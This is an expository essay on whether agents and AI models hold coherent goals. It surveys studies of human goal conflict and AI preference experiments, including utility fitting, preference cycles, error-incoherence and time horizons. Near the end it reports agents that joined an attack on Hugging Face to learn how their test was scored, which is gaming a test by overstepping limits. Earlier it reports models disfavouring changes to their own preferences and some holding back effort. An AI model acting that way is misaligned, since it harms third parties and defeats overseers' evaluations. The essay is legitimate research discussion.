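Turner suggests that utility is a measuring stick people use when they need it. Suppose a woman loves both dogs and diamonds. At the jeweller's, thinking only of diamonds, she pays an extra $300 for a barely larger stone. Then she passes an animal shelter and can't afford the $300 fee for a dog she would much rather have had. She could have avoided this by putting a rough price on each thing she loves. She doesn't need to apply those prices to every decision in her life, let alone to the whole history of the universe.

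One commenter on the essay describes growing coherence as the shards learning to interfere less with one another. On this view, an agent will tend to resolve the conflicts it notices among the things it cares about, without ever acquiring a single utility function for everything. That seems a realistic description of how people improve, and resolving such a conflict is enough for the woman with the novel and the piano to gain her four hours.

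Other commenters think the essay underrates single-minded machines. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, doesn't get distracted from winning. Agents with shifting values could also build a machine with fixed ones, just as people might. The essay's author replies that nobody knows how to design a capable single-minded agent directly, and that training doesn't produce one. A commenter answers that a builder could put a trained mind inside a loop that scores its plans against a fixed goal, much as Armstrong's human-level AI did with its oracle. This would be inefficient at first, but it would show that a system can pursue a single goal even if its parts have messy values.

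### Heylighen's defence of inconsistency

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen argues that inconsistent values make an agent more capable. He calls the inconsistency of human aims "not a bug, but a feature". When people are hungry they eat without restraint, and when they are less hungry they remember that they want to lose weight. Someone approaching a promising spot may turn and run at the crack of a twig, because it could mean an enemy is near, and fear overrides whatever was motivating them before. Heylighen thinks an agent obsessed with one aim would be too rigid to respond like this.

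But a coherent agent would run too. Suppose it assigns a utility of 10 to reaching the spot and −1,000 to being attacked. While it thinks the chance of an attack is 0.1 per cent, going on has an expected utility of 10 − 1 = 9, so it goes on. If the twig raises that chance to 5 per cent, the expected utility falls to 10 − 50 = −40, and it flees. Its beliefs changed, but its utility function stayed the same. An agent can also value a meal more when it is hungry without being inconsistent.

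Heylighen also says that competing values limit one another. A plan that looks excellent by one standard is often terrible by others, and people's other values tend to give them misgivings before they take the plan too far. Suppose an evaluator with hidden flaws approves one disastrous plan in ten. If three evaluators have unrelated flaws and each can veto a plan, only one disastrous plan in a thousand will get past them all. However, the three will also reject more good plans than one would, about 27 per cent if each wrongly rejects one in ten.

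An agent with one coherent goal could also have its plans checked. In a hospital, a pharmacist checks the doctor's prescriptions, though both want the patient to recover. A paperclip maximiser could have several separately built models check its plans for mistakes. Those checks would stop plans that were bad for paperclip production but not plans that were bad only for people, because the models would all share the goal of making paperclips. Human plans are more moderate partly because people care about many things, and an agent can care about many things coherently.

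Heylighen's strongest reply is that a real mind can't calculate how all its values trade off in every situation. Camara's results make this plausible, and several crude evaluators that each respond to part of a situation may be the best a limited agent can manage. But Heylighen also thinks the brain settles its conflicts, through an inner discussion of the different values before the person picks a goal. His reply therefore supports having many values and considering them before choosing, but it doesn't support having parts that keep undoing each other's work afterward.

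### What studies of people have found

Psychologists say that two goals conflict when pursuing one makes it harder to pursue the other. *Does Goal Conflict Necessarily Undermine Wellbeing?* gives the example of a student who wants good marks, new friends and the income from a part-time job, but doesn't have time for all three. Most research on such conflicts examines how people feel rather than how much they achieve.

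In two studies reported in *Conflict among personal strivings* (Emmons and King, 1988), 88 undergraduates each listed 15 things they typically tried to do, then rated how much these conflicted and how ambivalent they felt about each one. For example, the aim of keeping relationships on an equal footing conflicted with the aim of dominating and manipulating people. Students with more conflict and ambivalence reported more unpleasant emotions, depression and physical complaints. Those with more conflict had also been ill more often and made more visits to the health centre over the past year. The ratings were stable, and they predicted physical complaints a year later.

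In a third study, Emmons and King sampled what students were thinking and doing at random moments over three weeks. The students were less likely to act on the aims that conflicted or that they felt ambivalent about, but spent more time thinking about them. This comes closer to showing that conflict makes people less effective, but it doesn't show that the students got less done overall, since avoiding two conflicting aims leaves more time for the others.

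Later research mostly links goal conflict to distress. A 2017 meta-analysis by Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal combined the results of earlier studies and found that people with more goal conflict had more psychological distress and, to a lesser degree, less well-being, according to *Managing conflicting goals through prioritization?*. But *Goal conflict and well-being*, a 2015 review by Kelly, Mansell and Wood, covered four related problems and found weaker evidence of harm for goal conflict than for ambivalence or for falling short of one's ideals. *Why are hedonists less happy than eudaimonists?* found no statistically significant link between goal conflict and life satisfaction.

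It is also unclear whether goal conflict causes distress or distress causes goal conflict. A depressed person may have less energy for everything, so goals she once managed easily now seem to compete. The University of Exeter's *Goal conflict linked to psychological distress* reports a survey of more than 200 young adults in which conflict and ambivalence were each associated with symptoms of anxiety and depression, but neither predicted worsening symptoms over the following month. We would expect this result if distress caused the conflict or if something else caused both, though a month may have been too short to see an effect.

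There is less evidence about achievement. *Managing conflicting goals through prioritization?* cites research that links conflict to achieving fewer goals and describes *goal shielding*, in which thinking about one goal makes a competing goal harder to bring to mind. This helps people work on one thing at a time, so they may lose less to constant switching.

In *Successful negotiation of goal conflict between romantic partners predicts better goal outcomes*, a study of couples during the COVID-19 pandemic, goal conflict went with slightly less progress on goals. Each extra point of conflict that people perceived on a given day went with about 1.6 points less progress, when average progress was about 65. In weekly reports, the difference was about 2.2 points. The conflict was between two people rather than within one, and the participants judged their own progress, so a bad mood could have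 lowered their estimates without affecting what they did.

The economist Syngjoo Choi and colleagues (2014) had better measures of both choice and success. They asked more than a thousand Dutch adults to make 25 decisions, each dividing a budget between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to. The prices changed between decisions, so the researchers could check whether any utility function would fit all of a person's choices. They scored each person's consistency from 0 to 1, where 1 was perfect. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education and family circumstances.

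That is a large difference, and it concerns money people had rather than how they felt, but it is still a correlation. People who handle more money get more practice at such decisions, and someone who is generally careful might both save more and choose more consistently. The experiment also provides little evidence about conflicting goals, because a woman who cares equally about her novel and her piano could score a perfect 1. It measured something closer to having steady exchange rates, which people can have or lack whether they have one goal or many.

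These studies therefore give some support to the idea that inconsistency makes people less effective, and stronger support to the idea that conflict is unpleasant. The unpleasantness may not carry over to machines, since a planner need not be distressed by having conflicting goals.

### Capability and how much of it an agent applies

A conflicted agent may waste much of its ability and still have more to use than a unified one. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability C multiplied by the fraction f that it applies coherently:

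E = C × f

An agent with a total capability of 100 that applies 30 per cent of it coherently has an effective capability of 30. An agent with a capability of 20 that applies 90 per cent has only 18. The first agent stays ahead as long as it applies more than 18 per cent of its capability coherently. Sohl-Dickstein offered the idea as a caution about his own survey, in which people judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent. Even if those people were right, a more intelligent agent could be better at reaching its objectives. If its capability doubled from 100 to 200 while the share it applied coherently fell from 30 to 20 per cent, its effective capability would still rise from 30 to 40.

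The formula is only a sketch, since there is no agreed way to measure either quantity. Under the formula, whatever the agent doesn't apply coherently is idle, but it may in fact harm the agent's own goals. If 30 per cent of an agent's effort goes towards a goal and another 20 per cent goes towards undoing the results, the agent makes only about as much progress as 10 per cent of its effort would have made unopposed.

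Lapses can do much more damage to long plans than the formula implies. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of sticking to a 20-step plan at each step. If a single lapse ruins the plan, the agent will succeed only about 12 per cent of the time. If it can retry a step after a lapse, it will always finish, after an average of about 22 attempts at individual steps. Conflicting goals therefore put an agent at a much greater disadvantage in keeping a secret for years than in building a factory.

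A low fraction also doesn't make an agent harmless. In the first example, 70 of the conflicted agent's 100 units don't serve its objective, but they may serve other ends that people would also need to worry about. Similarly, a company whose departments work against each other may earn poor profits, but each department can still pollute a river.

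## Whether more capable AI systems are more coherent

Sohl-Dickstein's formula allows a more capable agent to be less coherent and still get more done. Researchers who have tried to measure whether AI systems actually become less coherent as they become more capable have got conflicting results. Larger language models made more consistent choices between possible outcomes in one set of experiments, but in another, larger models sometimes made less consistent mistakes.

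### Choices that fit a single ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models, 18 open and five proprietary, forced choices between outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed each model two at a time. The model had to answer "A" or "B" to say which it would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they concentrated on pairs that seemed close in value and on outcomes they had seldom asked about.

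They then looked for a utility function that would fit the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap in utility, relative to the noise, into a probability. Suppose less poverty has an average utility of 1, the kayak has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The gap divided by the noise is 1, so the language model should choose less poverty about 84 per cent of the time. If the gap were 2, it should do so about 98 per cent of the time.

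If a language model's preferences were incoherent, no set of utilities would predict its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to some of each model's choices, tested them on others, and found that they predicted larger models' choices more accurately. They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, violating transitivity. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The measured rate fell steeply with scale, to below 1 per cent in the largest models.

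Part of this fall may come from larger models answering more consistently, rather than from their preferences being better organised. Suppose a model has one fixed ranking, but each answer goes against it with probability e. Its answers about three outcomes will form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 9 per cent when e is 0.1 and about 1 per cent when e is 0.01. A small model and a large one could therefore have the same ranking but very different numbers of cycles. Still, a model with a rate below 1 per cent can have few preferences that would make it easy to money-pump, at least over these 500 outcomes.

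The larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. A model that assigns a utility of 1 to receiving $100 and 0 to receiving nothing should assign 0.5 to an even chance of either. The average gap between the utilities models assigned to such gambles and the expected utilities shrank with scale. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

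Some of the models' preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's answers about different numbers of lives that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. More capable models also had utilities more similar to one another's. This is some evidence against the likelihood version of the orthogonality thesis, since values were correlated with capability. But the similarity could arise because developers train these models on much of the same text, even if capability had no effect on values.

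The more capable models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their strongest preferences had flipped, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity. Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that present models resist such changes, and a model can rank an outcome low without trying to prevent it.

### Wording, order and more than one ranking

Language models can be very sensitive to how someone asks a question. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) cites one study in which formatting changes moved results by up to 76 percentage points, and another in which reordering the answer options moved results by 13 to 75 per cent. The paper re-examines a claim that one of OpenAI's reasoning models was much more utilitarian about trolley problems than GPT-4o. The original prompt asked for advice ("Should I pull the lever?") and named the dilemmas without describing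 them. With a prompt that avoided these problems, GPT-4o gave utilitarian answers 99 to 100 per cent of the time, like the reasoning models.

To guard against this, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, changed the labels "A" and "B", and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave the outcomes similar utilities each time. Averaging over both orders of the options is also sensible, but it can make a model that ignores the options look indifferent between them. A model that always answered "A", for example, would choose each outcome half the time.

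At least one study has replicated the basic result. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the same statistical method on seven newer models, asking about religions, animal species, countries and policies. On average, a single ranking predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. Qwen3.5 9B, which has only about nine billion weights, came close to that average, so a model doesn't have to be very large to give answers that fit one ranking.

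The remaining choices may not be random. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open models every pair from four lists of 50 items. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, or which of two people a runaway car should kill. The researchers used four wordings, random labels and both orders of each pair. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

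The study's main test is stricter than counting cycles. If a model chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent, it should choose A over C at least 90 per cent of the time, provided it has a single ranking and its answers about every item are equally noisy. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models fell short of this standard by more than such noise could explain. They still did so when the researchers examined one wording and one order at a time.

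The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted can explain some shortfalls of this kind, because it lets the utilities of some outcomes vary more than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0 and −0.1, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 9.5. The model would then choose A over B 84 per cent of the time but A over C only 64 per cent of the time, even though it has a single ranking with C below B. But it could not produce a lasting cycle like the one about the athlete, because in any pair the outcome with the higher average utility should win more than half the time.

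Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model may behave like a group of voters who each have a consistent ranking. Suppose it uses the ranking A, B, C for a third of its answers, B, C, A for another third, and C, A, B for the rest. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Wentworth's committee avoids such cycles because every member has a veto, but here a single voter decides each answer.

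A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ranking. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, while human answers gave about 2.6. Multiple rankings don't necessarily reflect rival sets of values. OLMo 3 7B also had an effective number of 4.9 on questions about city populations, which have right answers, so some of its rankings may be different ways of guessing. The method was also less reliable in trials with five true rankings than with four or fewer. The seven models were fairly small, and the study doesn't show whether larger ones have fewer rankings.

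This doesn't contradict the replication. One ranking might predict 94 choices out of 100 while the other six follow a different ranking. The customer who prefers more sugar only when she can taste the difference could also look almost perfectly consistent if researchers asked her mostly about other things.

Models can also be inconsistent about what other people want. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested models' judgements about how much a person would pay for things. If a model thinks someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a rug, it should also think she would pay $10 to exchange the rug for the lamp. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' judgements. An assistant that relied on these judgements could waste its owner's money, but the finding isn't evidence about a model's own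 goals.

### Whether models work for what they prefer

A paperclip maximiser would try harder if someone promised it more paperclips. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models also try harder for outcomes they prefer. They asked models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that the task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome high in the model's own ranking and one with an outcome low in it. Three AI judges then compared the two pieces of work without knowing which version each came from.

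The judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The models could have done better work. When the researchers added a plea for effort to the prompt, the judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time. The sponsor also affected the models' work. When the sponsor planned to fund something harmful, the judges preferred the result over work with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time, which suggests that some models held back.

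These results make it doubtful that the rankings represent goals in the sense the orthogonality thesis uses. The rankings could still affect behaviour, since writing a better essay is only one way to pursue an outcome, and a model may not have believed that its essay would save anyone. The 60 per cent figure for open questions is weaker evidence of a goal than it looks, because naming a painting to save is still only stating a preference.

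### The hot mess hypothesis

The hypothesis that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent comes from a survey that Sohl-Dickstein carried out in 2023. Four people listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, famous people and organisations. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, the entries that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the second. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Sohl-Dickstein also worked on, includes these results.

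This survey collected the impressions of eleven people, who agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence. More intelligent creatures may also seem less coherent because their plans are harder for people to follow.

The question combined how well a single fixed utility function explained an entity's behaviour with how far the entity undermined itself. In the discussion beneath *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical essay on the later study, one reader points out that the two can differ. A woman who loves her family, her garden and chess is harder to sum up in one goal than a thermostat, but she isn't necessarily undermining herself. Google is far more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees, but another reader agrees that it is probably less coherent.

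### Measuring consistent and inconsistent mistakes

For the later study, Hägele and colleagues measured the mistakes of AI models directly. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. A model that gave the same wrong answer all 30 times would score 0, and one whose answers varied but were right on average would score 1.

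A model can improve in both respects and still get a higher score, as in this invented example.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| More capable model | 5 | 15 | 20 | 75% |

The more capable model makes fewer mistakes, both consistent and inconsistent. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias fell by more than its variance did.

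On coding tasks, which the researchers scored by whether the model's code passed each of a set of tests, the formula can give a better model a higher error-incoherence. If the code passes a test in a share m of attempts, the squared bias is (1 − m)² and the variance is m(1 − m). These add up to 1 − m, the failure rate, and dividing the variance by that total gives an error-incoherence of m. If a model improved from passing the test 10 per cent of the time to 90 per cent, its error-incoherence would also rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Over many tests, the score depends on how the failures are spread. A model that always passes half the tests and never passes the rest scores 0, while one that passes every test half the time scores 50 per cent.

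Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, fixing bugs in real software, and questions on matters such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. On one question of the last kind, which the researchers chose as among the most variable, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

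The clearest result was that longer reasoning went with more error-incoherence. This held across all the kinds of task, whether the researchers measured length in words of reasoning or actions taken. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the result. To check this, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate as the others.

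That comparison holds difficulty constant, but it doesn't prove that reasoning for longer makes a model erratic. A question may have one wrong answer that takes only a few steps to reach and several that take longer arguments to justify. Longer attempts would then produce more varied mistakes because of the question, whichever model was answering it. Raising the reasoning budget so that models reasoned for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

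The results on model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, they did better overall, and their mistakes on easy general knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, their error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 was an exception on the general knowledge test. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

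Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with about 47,000 to five million weights, to imitate an optimiser. The task was like walking to the bottom of a valley by always stepping downhill, except that the valley had four dimensions and curved much more sharply in some directions than in others. Each model learned from thousands of correct routes, then had to find its own way from new starting points. The larger models ended closer to the bottom, but bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers infer that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

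Variance is also easier to remove than bias. Averaging E independent attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, and o4-mini's answers to the science questions followed this rule. If the more capable model in the table averaged five attempts, its variance would fall from 15 to 3 and its error-incoherence from 75 to 37.5 per cent. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions that an agent cannot undo, such as deleting a database.

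### What follows for future systems

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. In their summary, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. One of their reasons is that language models are not optimisers by nature, and very few of the possible systems of this general kind would optimise for a fixed goal.

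*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the rarity of optimisers among all possible systems is a poor guide to what AI companies will build. Very few possible systems would write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do, and AI companies are now training models to complete long and difficult tasks.

The essay's main criticism is of the word "incoherence", the measure's name in the first version of the paper. Readers naturally took it to mean that a system had no stable goals. But by that measure, a superintelligence that almost never made mistakes would be highly incoherent if the few it made were random, and a rock would be perfectly coherent. One commenter adds that good players of some games vary their moves on purpose, because a predictable player is easy to beat.

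The essay also argues that the small models in the valley experiment were not misaligned in the relevant sense, because they consistently missed the bottom for lack of ability, not because they were aiming elsewhere. And a system hiding a bad goal would behave well during tests, so its errors there would reveal nothing about that goal.

In a reply, the research team accepts some of this, saying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

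Another commenter defends the study's relevance by arguing that an AI that had become very competent while learning the wrong goal should fail consistently, like the game-playing agent that kept collecting keys when there were plenty of them. Random failures are therefore some evidence that a system is confused rather than competently pursuing another goal. This argument is reasonable for tasks where having the wrong goal would change what the AI does. It seems not to apply to a multiple-choice question about chemistry, because a paperclip maximiser and a conscientious assistant would both have reason to answer correctly.

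Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers wanted. Greater capability should shrink the first gap, along with the variance, but it does not close the second. The tasks in the study had clear right answers, so the second gap was negligible. The researchers worry that if developers trained a very capable system on a badly chosen objective, the second gap would eventually account for most of its error. A machine trained to maximise paperclips would be an example.

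### Longer tasks and shared aims

Several readers of the essay find it strange to say that AI is becoming less coherent when it can complete longer and longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which hardly affects the comparison.

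If a single lapse ruins a task and lapses are equally likely at every minute, GPT-4 has an 18 per cent chance of a lapse in each minute of work, and GPT-5 about 0.3 per cent. The newer model can have fewer lapses even if longer tasks produce more random failures, because METR compares different models, while the finding about reasoning length compares tasks and attempts for the same model. The time horizon also doesn't measure what kind of mistakes a model makes. A model that always completed the same half of the tasks of a given length would have the same success rate as one that completed each task half the time, but very different error-incoherence.

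A long horizon also doesn't show that a model has lasting goals, since METR's researchers set the tasks. But agents can acquire aims that nobody assigned. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently with the shared aim of learning how their test was scored. This is more like pursuing a badly chosen objective than getting distracted by poetry.

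The table shows why a system could do well on any of these measures without having a coherent goal of its own.

| Measure | What it compares | How a system without a coherent goal could do well |
|---|---|---|
| Preference cycles and fitted rankings | Choices between described outcomes | By ranking outcomes consistently but never acting on the ranking |
| Coherence survey | People's impressions of different entities | By behaving as simply as a thermostat |
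| Error-incoherence | Repeated attempts at the same task | By giving the same wrong answer every time |
| Time horizon | Success on tasks of different lengths | By finishing whatever task someone sets |

A system with a coherent goal could also score badly on some of these measures. A paperclip maximiser might choose at random between equally good suppliers, and its rare mistakes might differ each time. Its error-incoherence would then be close to 1, even though its only goal is to make paperclips.
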